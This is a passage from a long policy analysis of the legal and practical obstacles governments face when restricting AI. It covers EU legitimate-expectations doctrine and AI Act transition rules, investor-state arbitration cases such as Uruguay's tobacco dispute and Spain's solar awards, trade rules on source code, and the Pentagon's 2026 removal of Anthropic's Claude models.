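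In 1979 a Dutch dairy farmer named Mulder accepted a European Community payment to stop selling milk for five years. Before he returned, the Community introduced milk quotas, which the Netherlands based on each farm's production in 1983. Mulder had produced nothing that year, so he received no quota and could not start again. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1988 that the Community could not exclude him because he had accepted its offer. The Community then gave such farmers a quota of 60 percent of their former output, and the Court struck down that rule too. In 1992 the Court held the Community liable for Mulder's losses from the original exclusion, but it awarded no damages for the 60 percent rule because that breach was less serious.

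Most businesses have not received such a specific promise. In 1987, margarine makers complained about a scheme to sell surplus butter cheaply. The Court answered that a prudent trader who could have foreseen a measure cannot invoke the principle against it. The EU often has to adjust its policies to new circumstances, and it could hardly do so if every business could insist on the rules in force when it invested. A trader can also prepare for a foreseeable change, for example by charging more or investing less.

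Even a date written into a statute gives investors limited protection. German law exempted certain biofuels from tax until the end of 2009, but the government withdrew the exemption for some blends at the start of 2007. The producer Plantanol objected, and in 2009 the European Court of Justice held that EU law did not in principle forbid ending the exemption early. It left the German courts to decide whether a prudent producer could have foreseen the change. A data center owner in Europe would face the same question if a similar tax break ended early.

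An AI developer would find it hard to argue that EU safety rules changed without warning. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices, and the European Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses. A written assurance to one company about one model would give that company a stronger argument against a later change, so officials have reason to word informal advice to developers carefully.

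### Existing systems under the EU AI Act

Legislators often protect existing products even when no court would require it. In the AI Act, most of this transitional protection is in Article 111, which treats high-risk systems differently from general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose staff, those that schools use to assess students, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Their developers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and pass a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the rules. Systems already on the market when these duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

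The EU AI Act gives older general-purpose models extra time to comply but no lasting exemption. Developers have had to meet transparency and copyright duties for new models since August 2, 2025, and have until August 2, 2027, to meet them for models released earlier. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*, the later date was meant to let suppliers adapt their models. Developers replace their leading models so often that few of the older ones are likely to matter much by then.

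The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. Six days before the first date, an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect and postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. It gives administrative reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, as were the national supervisory authorities, so keeping the original dates would have raised costs by more than the legislators thought justified. Companies had lobbied for a delay, but the law does not present it as protection for money they had already invested.

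The Commission had wanted the rules to take effect six or twelve months after it decided that the standards were ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between enforcing rules that companies can't easily follow and passing another delay.

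The 16-month postponement also lets more systems qualify for the exemption, because the cut-off moved with the start date. Some of these systems can stay exempt for as long as they are sold. Suppose a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027. The amended law treats every later copy of the same type and model as already on the market, so the company can still sell the tool to thousands of new private employers in 2032 without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply. A rival that launches a similar tool in January 2028 has to comply from the first sale.

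| Already on the EU market | Before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses | December 2, 2027 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | The same dates | Must comply by August 2, 2030 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Must comply by August 2, 2027 |
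| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | August 2, 2026 | Had to start marking their output by December 2, 2026 |

How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance with the rules or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the language model inside a hiring tool would probably qualify, because the new model may judge candidates differently, but correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would not. Many AI products change so often that they may lose the exemption within a year or two. But a company could put off a useful safety improvement to keep the exemption, much as the owners of old American coal plants had reason to avoid upgrades.

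The EU gave existing products no such exemption where it considered the harm serious enough. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Developers had about four months to prepare, and the ban has applied to both old and new systems since December 2, 2026. A legislature that feared a catastrophe from AI could likewise give short notice and make no exception for models already in use.

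Companies that prepared early also have a grievance, because they paid for lawyers, documentation and testing to meet the original legal deadline of August 2026, while rivals that waited saved the money. The principle of legitimate expectations is unlikely to help the companies that prepared early. If the EU keeps moving its deadlines, prudent companies will learn to put off preparing for them.

### From voluntary testing to mandatory approval

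Imagine that Congress has given a US agency the power to require approval before developers release powerful AI models. For two years the agency has run a voluntary program in which developers submit a model 30 days before release, receive the test results and then decide for themselves what to do. Its guidance describes this as sufficient for current models. The agency now wants to require approval, with a review of up to 90 days. To defend that change in court, it would need a written record along these lines:

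- **The change itself.** The agency quotes its earlier statement that voluntary testing was sufficient and says that it no longer believes this.
- **The evidence.** It reports that developers released 4 of the 30 models it tested without fixing serious flaws that it had pointed out. Because this contradicts its earlier finding, it explains what it has learned since.
- **The reliance.** It asks developers what they did because of the old policy. One replies that it has promised customers a new model in June and expects to earn $600 million from it during the 90 days of review. The agency finds that the developer could earn $450 million in that time by continuing to sell its existing model, which leaves a loss of $150 million.
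- **The alternatives.** It considers a 45-day review, a rule for only the most capable models, and a later start for developers with signed contracts. It gives a reason for accepting or rejecting each.
- **The earlier promises.** Its guidance had told developers that voluntary test results would count in any later review. It either uses those results or explains why they are no longer good enough.

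Officials would have to finish this work before they issued the rule, because in the DACA case the Supreme Court refused to consider reasons the government gave nine months late. Even if officials accepted the $150 million figure, they could conclude that the danger of releasing a flawed model outweighed that loss and apply the rule in June without paying the developer anything.

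## Do investment treaties and trade agreements add further limits?

A government may owe a foreign company money under a treaty even if it owes the company nothing under its own law. More than 2,500 investment treaties are in force, and most let an investor from one member country claim damages directly from the government of another. Trade agreements are promises between governments, and some forbid particular kinds of regulation, including some ways of inspecting software. These treaties and agreements affect AI safety restrictions more narrowly than one might expect from the number of treaties, partly because many of the largest AI investments are not covered by an investment treaty.

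### From claim to award

Suppose a Dutch company builds a data center in a country that has an investment treaty with the Netherlands, and the country then bans the work done there. The company notifies the government and usually has to allow about six months for a settlement. If they don't settle, it can start an investor-state arbitration, often at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank Group. Each side normally picks one arbitrator, and a third presides. The arbitrators decide whether the treaty applies, whether the government broke it and how much it owes, but they almost never order a government to repeal a rule.

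Neither side can appeal an ICSID award, although a committee can annul it for a serious defect, such as a tribunal exceeding its powers. More than 150 countries have agreed to enforce the financial part of these awards as if it were a final judgment of their own courts. If the government refuses to pay, the investor can ask courts abroad to seize the government's commercial property there.

Investors rely mainly on two standards. Indirect expropriation, the treaty counterpart of a regulatory taking, generally requires the loss of nearly all of an investment's value, which few investors can prove. Fair and equitable treatment is vaguer. Tribunals have read it to ban arbitrary conduct and protect an investor's legitimate expectations, and an investor can win on this ground even if the business survives. Some arbitrators find such expectations only where the state made a specific promise to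 the investor, while others accept a general law designed to attract investment. The outcome of many disputes about changed rules depends on which view the tribunal takes.

Governments respond to investors' claims with the police powers doctrine, under which a state owes no compensation for a good-faith, nondiscriminatory rule that protects public welfare. The doctrine is mainly a defense against expropriation claims, but tribunals also give weight to a state's right to regulate when they decide whether it treated an investor fairly.

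### Tobacco in Uruguay

The best-known test of that defense is *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016). Uruguay had limited each cigarette brand to one variant, because it thought names like "light" and colors like gold misled smokers, and had required health warnings to cover 80 percent of the front and back of each pack. Philip Morris withdrew seven of its 13 variants and claimed about $22 million under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay.

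The tribunal rejected the whole claim. It found no expropriation because the tobacco business had kept most of its value, and it held that the rules were in any case a valid use of police powers. The arbitrators said that a cigarette maker could only have expected "progressively more stringent regulation", given what everyone knew about smoking. One of the three dissented in part, finding that Uruguay had adopted the single-variant rule without enough evidence or deliberation. Philip Morris had to pay $7 million of Uruguay's legal costs, which were about $10 million.

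An AI safety restriction would fit this reasoning fairly well, since developers such as Anthropic have already told investors to expect new rules. Evidence is the weak point, because Uruguay could cite decades of medical research and a World Health Organization treaty, whereas a government that restricts AI may be acting on a danger that has not yet materialized. Mark McLaughlin, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* (2023), argues that the outcome of such disputes is hard to predict under existing treaties. He recommends rewriting the treaties to refer to international AI standards, which would give arbitrators something to measure a rule against.

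### Spain's solar subsidies

Spain lost many of its cases because it had promised payments to renewable power producers and then changed the terms. A 2007 decree offered producers either a fixed price for each unit of electricity, which rose with inflation, or a premium on top of the market price. *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1235* (2025) puts the target return for solar thermal plants at up to 8 percent under the fixed price and 7 to 11 percent under the premium. The decree also exempted plants already running from later tariff revisions. One German investor said it had a 25-year guarantee, according to EU Reporter.

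Investors built far more than the government had planned for, and the electricity system ran up a debt of tens of billions of euros. Spain first trimmed the payments. In 2013 it replaced the inflation adjustment with a lower index and then abolished the 2007 scheme, including for existing plants. Those plants would now receive enough support to earn a return of about 7.4 percent, which looked close to the old target. But officials calculated the return from the costs of a standard plant over its whole life, so high earnings in the early years could reduce later payments.

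Spanish owners had to sue in Spanish courts, which dismissed virtually all the claims in full, according to Silván and Manzanedo (2025) in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*. Even before the 2007 scheme, Spain's Supreme Court had held that producers were entitled to a reasonable return, not to an unchanged tariff. Foreign owners could use the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, and many tribunals found that Spain had treated them unfairly. A foreign owner could therefore win millions in compensation even when a Spanish owner of the same kind of plant received nothing for the same cut.

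By March 2025 foreign investors had brought 51 claims against Spain for a total of €10.6 billion, according to *La Comisión Europea rechaza que España abone a Antin la compensación* (MITECO, 2025), a press release from Spain's energy ministry. Tribunals had decided 43 of them. Spain had won ten, annulment committees had struck down three awards and three claimants had withdrawn, which leaves 27 losses. The awards totalled €1.514 billion. The ministry says its lawyers got the sums claimed reduced by 85 percent. The amount claimed is therefore a poor guide to the amount awarded. Gómez, Mateo Pavía and Aránguez (2026), in *2025 Arbitration Year In Review*, count 52 claims and the same 27 losses.

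Spain has paid almost none of this. In June 2025 it paid €32 million on an award to the Japanese company JGC, which was still the only award it had paid by August 2026, according to Sánchez de la Cruz (2026), in *Bruselas investiga el único pago que ha hecho España por los laudos*. El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026) reported that 27 awards worth €1.75 billion were outstanding by October. With interest and legal costs, the unpaid total had reached €2.367 billion by November, according to Sánchez de la Cruz (2026), in *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos*.

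### Why EU law stands in the way

One of the EU's two objections to payment is that arbitration removes disputes about EU law from EU courts. For this reason, its Court of Justice held in *Achmea* in 2018 that an investor from one EU country cannot take another EU country to arbitration under a treaty between the two countries. In 2021 it applied the same reasoning to the Energy Charter Treaty.

The other objection concerns subsidies. EU countries need the Commission's approval before they subsidize companies, and Spain did not ask for it in 2007. The Commission argues that compensating investors for the loss of an unapproved subsidy amounts to paying the subsidy. In March 2025 it forbade Spain to pay a €101 million award to the investor Antin. This reasoning lets Spain benefit from its own failure to seek approval, but the Commission replies that nobody can legitimately expect to keep unlawful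 aid, according to *EU Commission to defend Spain in €106 million US energy lawsuit* (Pacheco, 2026).

Gómez and colleagues thought that the subsidy objection did not apply to JGC, which is from outside the EU. But in August 2026 the Commission started investigating that payment too. Its preliminary view, given in *Commission opens in-depth State aid investigation into arbitration award*, is that the award is state aid. That argument may not last, because in November Athanasios Rantos, an adviser to the Court of Justice, recommended annulling the Commission's finding that a similar award against Romania was state aid. He reasoned that repairing harm is different from granting an advantage. His opinion does not bind the Court, and the *Achmea* objection would remain even if the Court followed it.

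Courts outside the EU have mostly sided with the investors. On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal against a ruling that American courts can hear these enforcement cases, according to Troutman's *After Twin Cert Denials, D.C. Courts Cement Path for Enforcing Arbitral Awards* (2026). El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026) reported that US courts had issued 13 judgments against Spain by October. An Australian court upheld enforcement of four awards worth €470 million.

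Many of the original investors have sold their awards to funds that specialize in collecting such debts, which has given Spain another defense. On November 2, an English court refused to let one such fund, Blasket, take over an award, because a private party cannot transfer a treaty right without the state's consent (WilmerHale's *Court of Appeal Rules that ICSID Awards Cannot be Assigned or Enforced*, 2026). Belgian courts have ruled both for and against Spain. They ordered the seizure of €482 million in air traffic payments due to a Spanish state company (The Corner's *Belgian Courts Seize €482 Million from Spanish State-Owned Enaire*), but in October 2026 Spain won a case there against Blasket and recovered €75.7 million (Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables*, 2026).

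Spain has left the Energy Charter Treaty, but until 2045 the treaty still protects investments made before Spain left. Spain's 2013 reform has stayed in force throughout. The closest AI parallel to Spain's case is a government that promises data centers cheap power or a tax exemption for 20 years and then withdraws the benefit to save money. A rule against training dangerous models would be more like Uruguay's tobacco law, unless the government had promised the developer that no such rule would apply.

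### Promises to freeze the law

Some contracts contain that kind of promise in a stabilization clause, which either exempts a project from later changes in the law or obliges the government to compensate the investor for the cost of those changes. Oil and mining companies have long asked for such clauses in countries where they distrust the government. Andrea Shemberg's *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights* (2008), which examined nearly 90 contracts and models, found that the broadest clauses came mainly from developing countries and could cover new social and environmental laws. Investors have a reasonable case for these clauses because a finished mine or data center is so exposed to new rules.

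No published data center or chip agreement appears to exempt a developer from future AI safety law. Tax agreements like Virginia's protect developers from changes to only one tax. But governments keep many data center and chip agreements secret or redact them, so the published ones are weak evidence that no such exemption exists. The terms of Stargate UAE, for instance, are largely unknown.

Argentina offers broader protection through a 2024 law, which guarantees 30 years of stable tax, customs and currency rules to qualifying investments of at least $200 million and lets investors take disputes to international arbitration. In October 2025, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy announced plans to use this scheme for a data center project in Argentina worth up to $25 billion. The tax guarantee would not cover a safety restriction, but it might cover a special tax on AI computing.

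### Which AI investments have a treaty?

An investor can use arbitration only if its home country and the host country have both agreed to it. American companies cannot bring treaty claims over their data centers in the US, however much they have spent. The position of some other investments is less obvious:

| Investment | Is there a treaty with arbitration? |
|---|---|
| Taiwanese chip maker TSMC's plants in Arizona | No |
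| Japanese investor SoftBank's stake in US data centers | No |
| US companies' stakes in Stargate UAE | No US treaty with the UAE |
| US companies' data centers in Britain, Germany, France or India | No US treaty with these countries |
| South Korean chip maker Samsung's plant in Texas | Yes, the US–South Korea trade agreement |
| OpenAI's planned project in Argentina | Yes, a 1991 US–Argentina treaty |

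Companies can sometimes get around a gap in treaty coverage by investing through a subsidiary in a third country, but they have to do it before a dispute is foreseeable. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company before challenging Australia's plain cigarette packaging, and in 2015 a tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights because the move came too late.

Newer agreements also protect investors less. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) abolished investor-state arbitration between the US and Canada, and most US investors in Mexico can no longer bring claims for indirect expropriation or unfair treatment. The US has never lost an investor-state case. The Canadian company TC Energy sought $15 billion after President Biden canceled the Keystone XL pipeline permit. A tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024 because NAFTA, the agreement that the USMCA replaced,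 had already ended when Biden acted.

### Rules against demanding source code

The same agreement limits AI regulation more directly. Under Article 19.16 of the USMCA, a member country may not demand access to the source code of a company from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. Canada would probably break this rule if it required every American developer to hand over its code before releasing a model. The rule does not stop the US from demanding code from American developers.

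The exceptions are substantial. A regulator or court may require a company to provide code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against leaks. The digital trade chapter does not apply to government purchasing, and general exceptions allow measures necessary to protect human life or essential security. It is unclear whether "a specific examination" could include a routine check of every new model. It is also unclear whether model weights count as source code, since no programmer wrote them as instructions. Testers who only send questions to a model and study its answers don't need the code.

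Kristina Irion's *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law* (2021) warned that a similar source code clause in global trade talks could obstruct outside audits of AI systems, and that the exceptions were too uncertain for regulators to rely on. But companies have good reasons to want the clause. It stops governments from demanding valuable code as a condition of market access and passing it to local rivals, and disclosure would also create more copies of advanced AI systems that thieves could steal. In 2023 the US withdrew its support for source code rules in the global talks to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

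The US has since returned to the idea in its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia, which bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to share technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. It used much of the same template for further deals in early 2026, though the wording varies by country. A partner whose AI rule breaks such a promise risks higher tariffs but does not owe the developer damages. The tariffs would hurt the partner's exporters, who may then lobby against the rule.

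### Does the threat of arbitration deter regulators?

Critics of investment treaties fear "regulatory chill", in which governments drop or weaken good rules to avoid claims. Rules can also be delayed. In 2013, New Zealand's government announced that it would hold back its plain packaging law for tobacco until the legal challenges to Australia's were resolved, and Parliament passed the law only in 2016. Carolina Moehlecke, in *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2020), found evidence that the tobacco cases had slowed similar measures in other countries.

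Christine Côté's 2014 doctoral thesis, *A Chilling Effect?*, however, found no observable sign that investor claims had held back health, safety and environmental rules, and many of the Canadian regulators she surveyed knew little about them. But officials in Canada told Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott, in interviews for *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* (2016), that ministries had begun checking proposals for trade and investment risks. Both findings can be true if lawyers at the center of government worry about treaties while the specialists who draft rules do not. Researchers also have trouble counting rules that officials never proposed.

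Spain cut its subsidies despite the treaty and kept the cuts after losing 27 cases. It partly relented in 2019, when a decree let existing plants keep the 7.4 percent return until 2031 if their owners gave up their claims. On this evidence, arbitration is more likely to delay an AI restriction or soften its terms than to prevent it, and the effect should be strongest in smaller countries that host foreign data centers. A country with a modest budget may not want to spend several years and $10 million on lawyers to defend a restriction, even if it would win.

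## How hard is it for a government to stop using an AI system it depends on?

A government that restricts an AI system may also have to stop using it, which takes money and working time even if no company sues. The best measurement of this burden so far comes from the US Department of Defense, which took about seven months in 2026 to remove Anthropic's Claude models from its systems, even though it had rival models to replace them with. A restriction on all advanced models would rule out such replacements, and users would lose far more.

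### How an agency comes to depend on one model

A switching cost is the money, time and output a user loses by replacing one system with another. The economist Paul Klemperer listed several sources of switching costs in *Competition When Consumers Have Switching Costs* (1995). A new product may not work with equipment the buyer already owns, staff have to learn how to use it, and buyers can't be sure how good it is until they try it.

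Sellers can exploit these costs by charging little at first and more once leaving would be expensive. Suppose an agency pays a vendor $20 million a year, a rival would do the same work for the same price, and switching would cost $12 million. If the agency plans three years ahead, the vendor can charge up to $4 million a year extra before the agency would save money by leaving. The discounts that AI companies now give US agencies may partly be meant to create this kind of dependence.

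The Pentagon's dependence on Claude began with security approval. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the reviews for classified networks, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run there, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* A rival must pass its own reviews before it can replace Claude. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months."

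Staff then built their own tools on the approved model. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, some Pentagon employees created agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to search large amounts of data. Others set up workflows, or series of automated tasks, and many programmers wrote software with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

They also learned which prompts Claude handled badly and which of its answers needed checking. That knowledge is much less useful once the model changes. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, expected slightly more of it during the switch because people would be checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

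The department also depended on Claude through its contractors. An agency can use a model this way without ever buying it. The software company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyze intelligence and choose targets. Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it to remove Claude.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one AI model for another is simple, and the magazine put the time needed at minutes. Almost all of the difficulty of switching comes from the approvals, tools and habits that surround the model.

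### How dependence weakens oversight

Switching costs can also make an AI system more dangerous to rely on. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models the relationship between an AI vendor and its customer. The vendor first decides how open its system will be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer buys the system if it meets a minimum standard of openness, then decides how closely to monitor it. A regulator can penalize the vendor only if someone produces evidence.

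Monitoring costs the customer money, and it is worthwhile only if the customer can use what it finds, for example by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. A customer that can't realistically leave has less reason to monitor. The vendor knows this, so it meets the minimum standard on paper and spends less on preventing harm.

In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor takes no precautions. When high switching costs leave the customer with a tenth of its normal leverage, it hardly monitors the vendor, and the chance of harm is 37 percent. If the customer keeps half its leverage, the chance falls to 27 percent. Adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero, because the vendor then expects someone other than the customer to find the evidence.

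Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the numbers are not evidence of how often real systems cause harm. But if the mechanism is right, an agency that depends heavily on one model will find a restriction harder to adopt and may also need it more. The result on audits is encouraging, because a government can require audits without first reducing its dependence.

The model assumes that the customer wants more safety than the vendor would choose to provide, but in the dispute over Claude, the vendor wanted to keep safety limits that the customer wanted to remove.

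### The dispute over Claude's limits

Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for a wide range of national security work, but its contract terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term.

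Anthropic refused on February 26. It said the proposed compromise wording would let the government disregard the safeguards "at will," PBS reported. The company considered AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and it considered domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. It said its limits on these two uses did not affect current operations.

The government's case rested on its dependence on Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute sides with the Pentagon and argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. A military that can't quickly replace the product has good reason to worry about this. But that worry applies to any sole supplier, and the Pentagon could have reduced the risk by approving a second model without calling Anthropic a security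 threat.

Officials knew that replacing Claude would be hard. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) quotes one who conceded in mid-February that other companies' models were "just behind" for specialized government work. President Trump still ordered all federal agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's products. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by September 2.

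Ending the contract was a minor problem, since agencies can usually terminate a purchase for convenience. The department still had to remove Claude from everything people had built on it.

### Seven months of removal

Many staff did not want to comply. In the March Air Force Times report, a contractor said career IT staff considered the order "stupid" because they had finally made military users comfortable with AI. Some employees delayed because they were still building workflows with Claude. Others went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. One official said people were obeying because "no one wants to end their career over this."

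Some also hoped the policy would change. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to switch to a rival permanently or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Doubts about whether a restriction will last can therefore delay it, because the people carrying it out don't want to rebuild their systems twice.

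Companies that feared for their defense contracts moved sooner. Within days of the ban, an investor at J2 Ventures said ten of the firm's start-ups had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, gave Reuters the longest estimate. He said that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. The department turned out to be much faster:

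| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| March 6 | The department orders removal within 180 days |
| June 8 | It is still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems |
| July | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1 |
| September 2 | The 180 days run out |
| September 10 | A senior official says that about 90 percent of the classified work has moved |
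| October 5 | The BBC reports that the department has stopped using Claude |

The June and July entries come from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) and TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). The Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relayed the BBC's report, which attributed the delay to Claude being in several different systems. The article describes the department as about two months late, but early October is only about five weeks after the department's end-of-August target.

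Several things probably explain why the move took about half as long as Saunders had feared. The department already had contracts with three rival developers, and OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the designation. The order also came from the defense secretary, which gave security reviewers a strong reason to hurry. Saunders was estimating how long certification normally takes, and few software projects get such high-level attention.

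The 90 percent figure came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the move as a success. He didn't explain what he was counting. If he was counting systems, the last 10 percent could have included the hardest ones to move.

It is also unclear how well the replacements work. Michael told Vincent that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, because the companies had released better models since then. Another official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government computers. The official blamed the department's GenAI.mil platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email,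 so the comparison is not a fair test of the new models.

None of these officials gave a total cost. The department took seven months, but that figure doesn't include the hours staff spent rebuilding tools or the work they did more slowly in the meantime.

### When did Maven switch?

Maven would be the most useful single test because it was a large system with Claude built into it. In September, Michael said that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago," but it is hard to tell from the other reports how many months.

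On March 20, Marine Corps colonel Arlon Smith said that his service would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. One service can stop using a feature long before the supplier has rebuilt the software for everyone, so his statement doesn't show that the whole department switched within weeks. Tech Times reported in June that the department was still testing replacements on its classified systems. The Korean account of the BBC's report lists Maven among the systems that had contained Claude but doesn't include the date Palantir removed it.

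The accounts are consistent if Palantir finished the switch in June or July, three to five months after the order, though Michael gave no date and it could have finished earlier. Palantir's Maven-related contracts are potentially worth more than $1 billion. Even a July finish would mean that a contractor with that much at stake could rebuild an important military system in less than half a year.

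### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. A case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with the wider bans, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

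Judge Lin issued a preliminary ruling for Anthropic on March 26, but in April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars. The removal continued while both cases were pending.

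On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim." She struck down the designation before her and blocked both Trump's ban across the federal government and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic.

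The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised a "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

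Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, while other agencies can use Claude again. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reported that 17 former national security officials supported the request a week later, arguing that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors." The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

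Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon might not go back to Claude. The department and its contractors have now built their workflows around rivals' models, so going back would mean the work and expense of switching a second time.

### What if there is no substitute?

The Pentagon replaced one advanced model with others of similar ability. A safety restriction could instead cover all frontier models, the most capable models from any developer. The cost to an agency would depend on what it could still use. For example, a hypothetical agency saves $100 million a year with its current AI system. It would save $90 million with a rival's model, $75 million with an older model from the same vendor, and $20 million with ordinary software that has no language model. The next generation of its current system would save $110 million.

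| What the restriction requires | One-time cost ($ million) | Yearly loss ($ million) | Total over three years ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next generation of models | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Replace one vendor with a rival | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Go back to the vendor's older model | 10 | 25 | 85 |
| Give up all frontier models and older language models | 30 | 80 | 270 |

In the second row, more than half of the total is the one-time cost of switching, which the Claude episode helps to measure. In the last row, almost all of the total is the yearly loss from working without AI, and the episode provides very little evidence about that loss. Buying from several vendors protects an agency against losing one of them, but not against a rule that applies to them all.

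The first row matters most for the restrictions governments are most likely to consider. A training limit or an approval requirement for new models would let agencies keep the systems they already use, and they would lose only the improvements they had expected. An agency's dependence on its current system is therefore a much weaker argument against such rules than against withdrawing that system.

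The Commerce Department's June 2026 order took away only Anthropic's two most advanced released models, and they returned on July 1. Customers who relied on them could use an older Claude model, try a rival's or wait. For an interruption of a month or less, any of these would usually be cheaper than rebuilding software around another company's model. If customers had expected the order to last a year, more would have paid to switch, and some would have stayed with their new supplier after it ended. The order is therefore weaker evidence about switching costs than the Pentagon's longer and more thorough removal.

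The Pentagon's decision is also limited evidence about safety restrictions, because Hegseth wanted fewer limits on military AI and was willing to accept months of disruption to get them. If a safety agency told military leaders to give up a model, they might use the same disruption to argue for an exemption. The courts might also be less helpful to that agency, since the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon's judgment about which tools it needed.

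A phase-out of several months is also too slow for an urgent danger. Reuters reported that the military kept using Claude during the conflict with Iran after the designation. Continued use is easier to accept if the complaint is about contract terms than if the model itself might cause a disaster. A regulator that found an immediate danger would have to either cut off users before they had a replacement or leave the model running while they looked for one.

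## How do public money and national strategies create political resistance?

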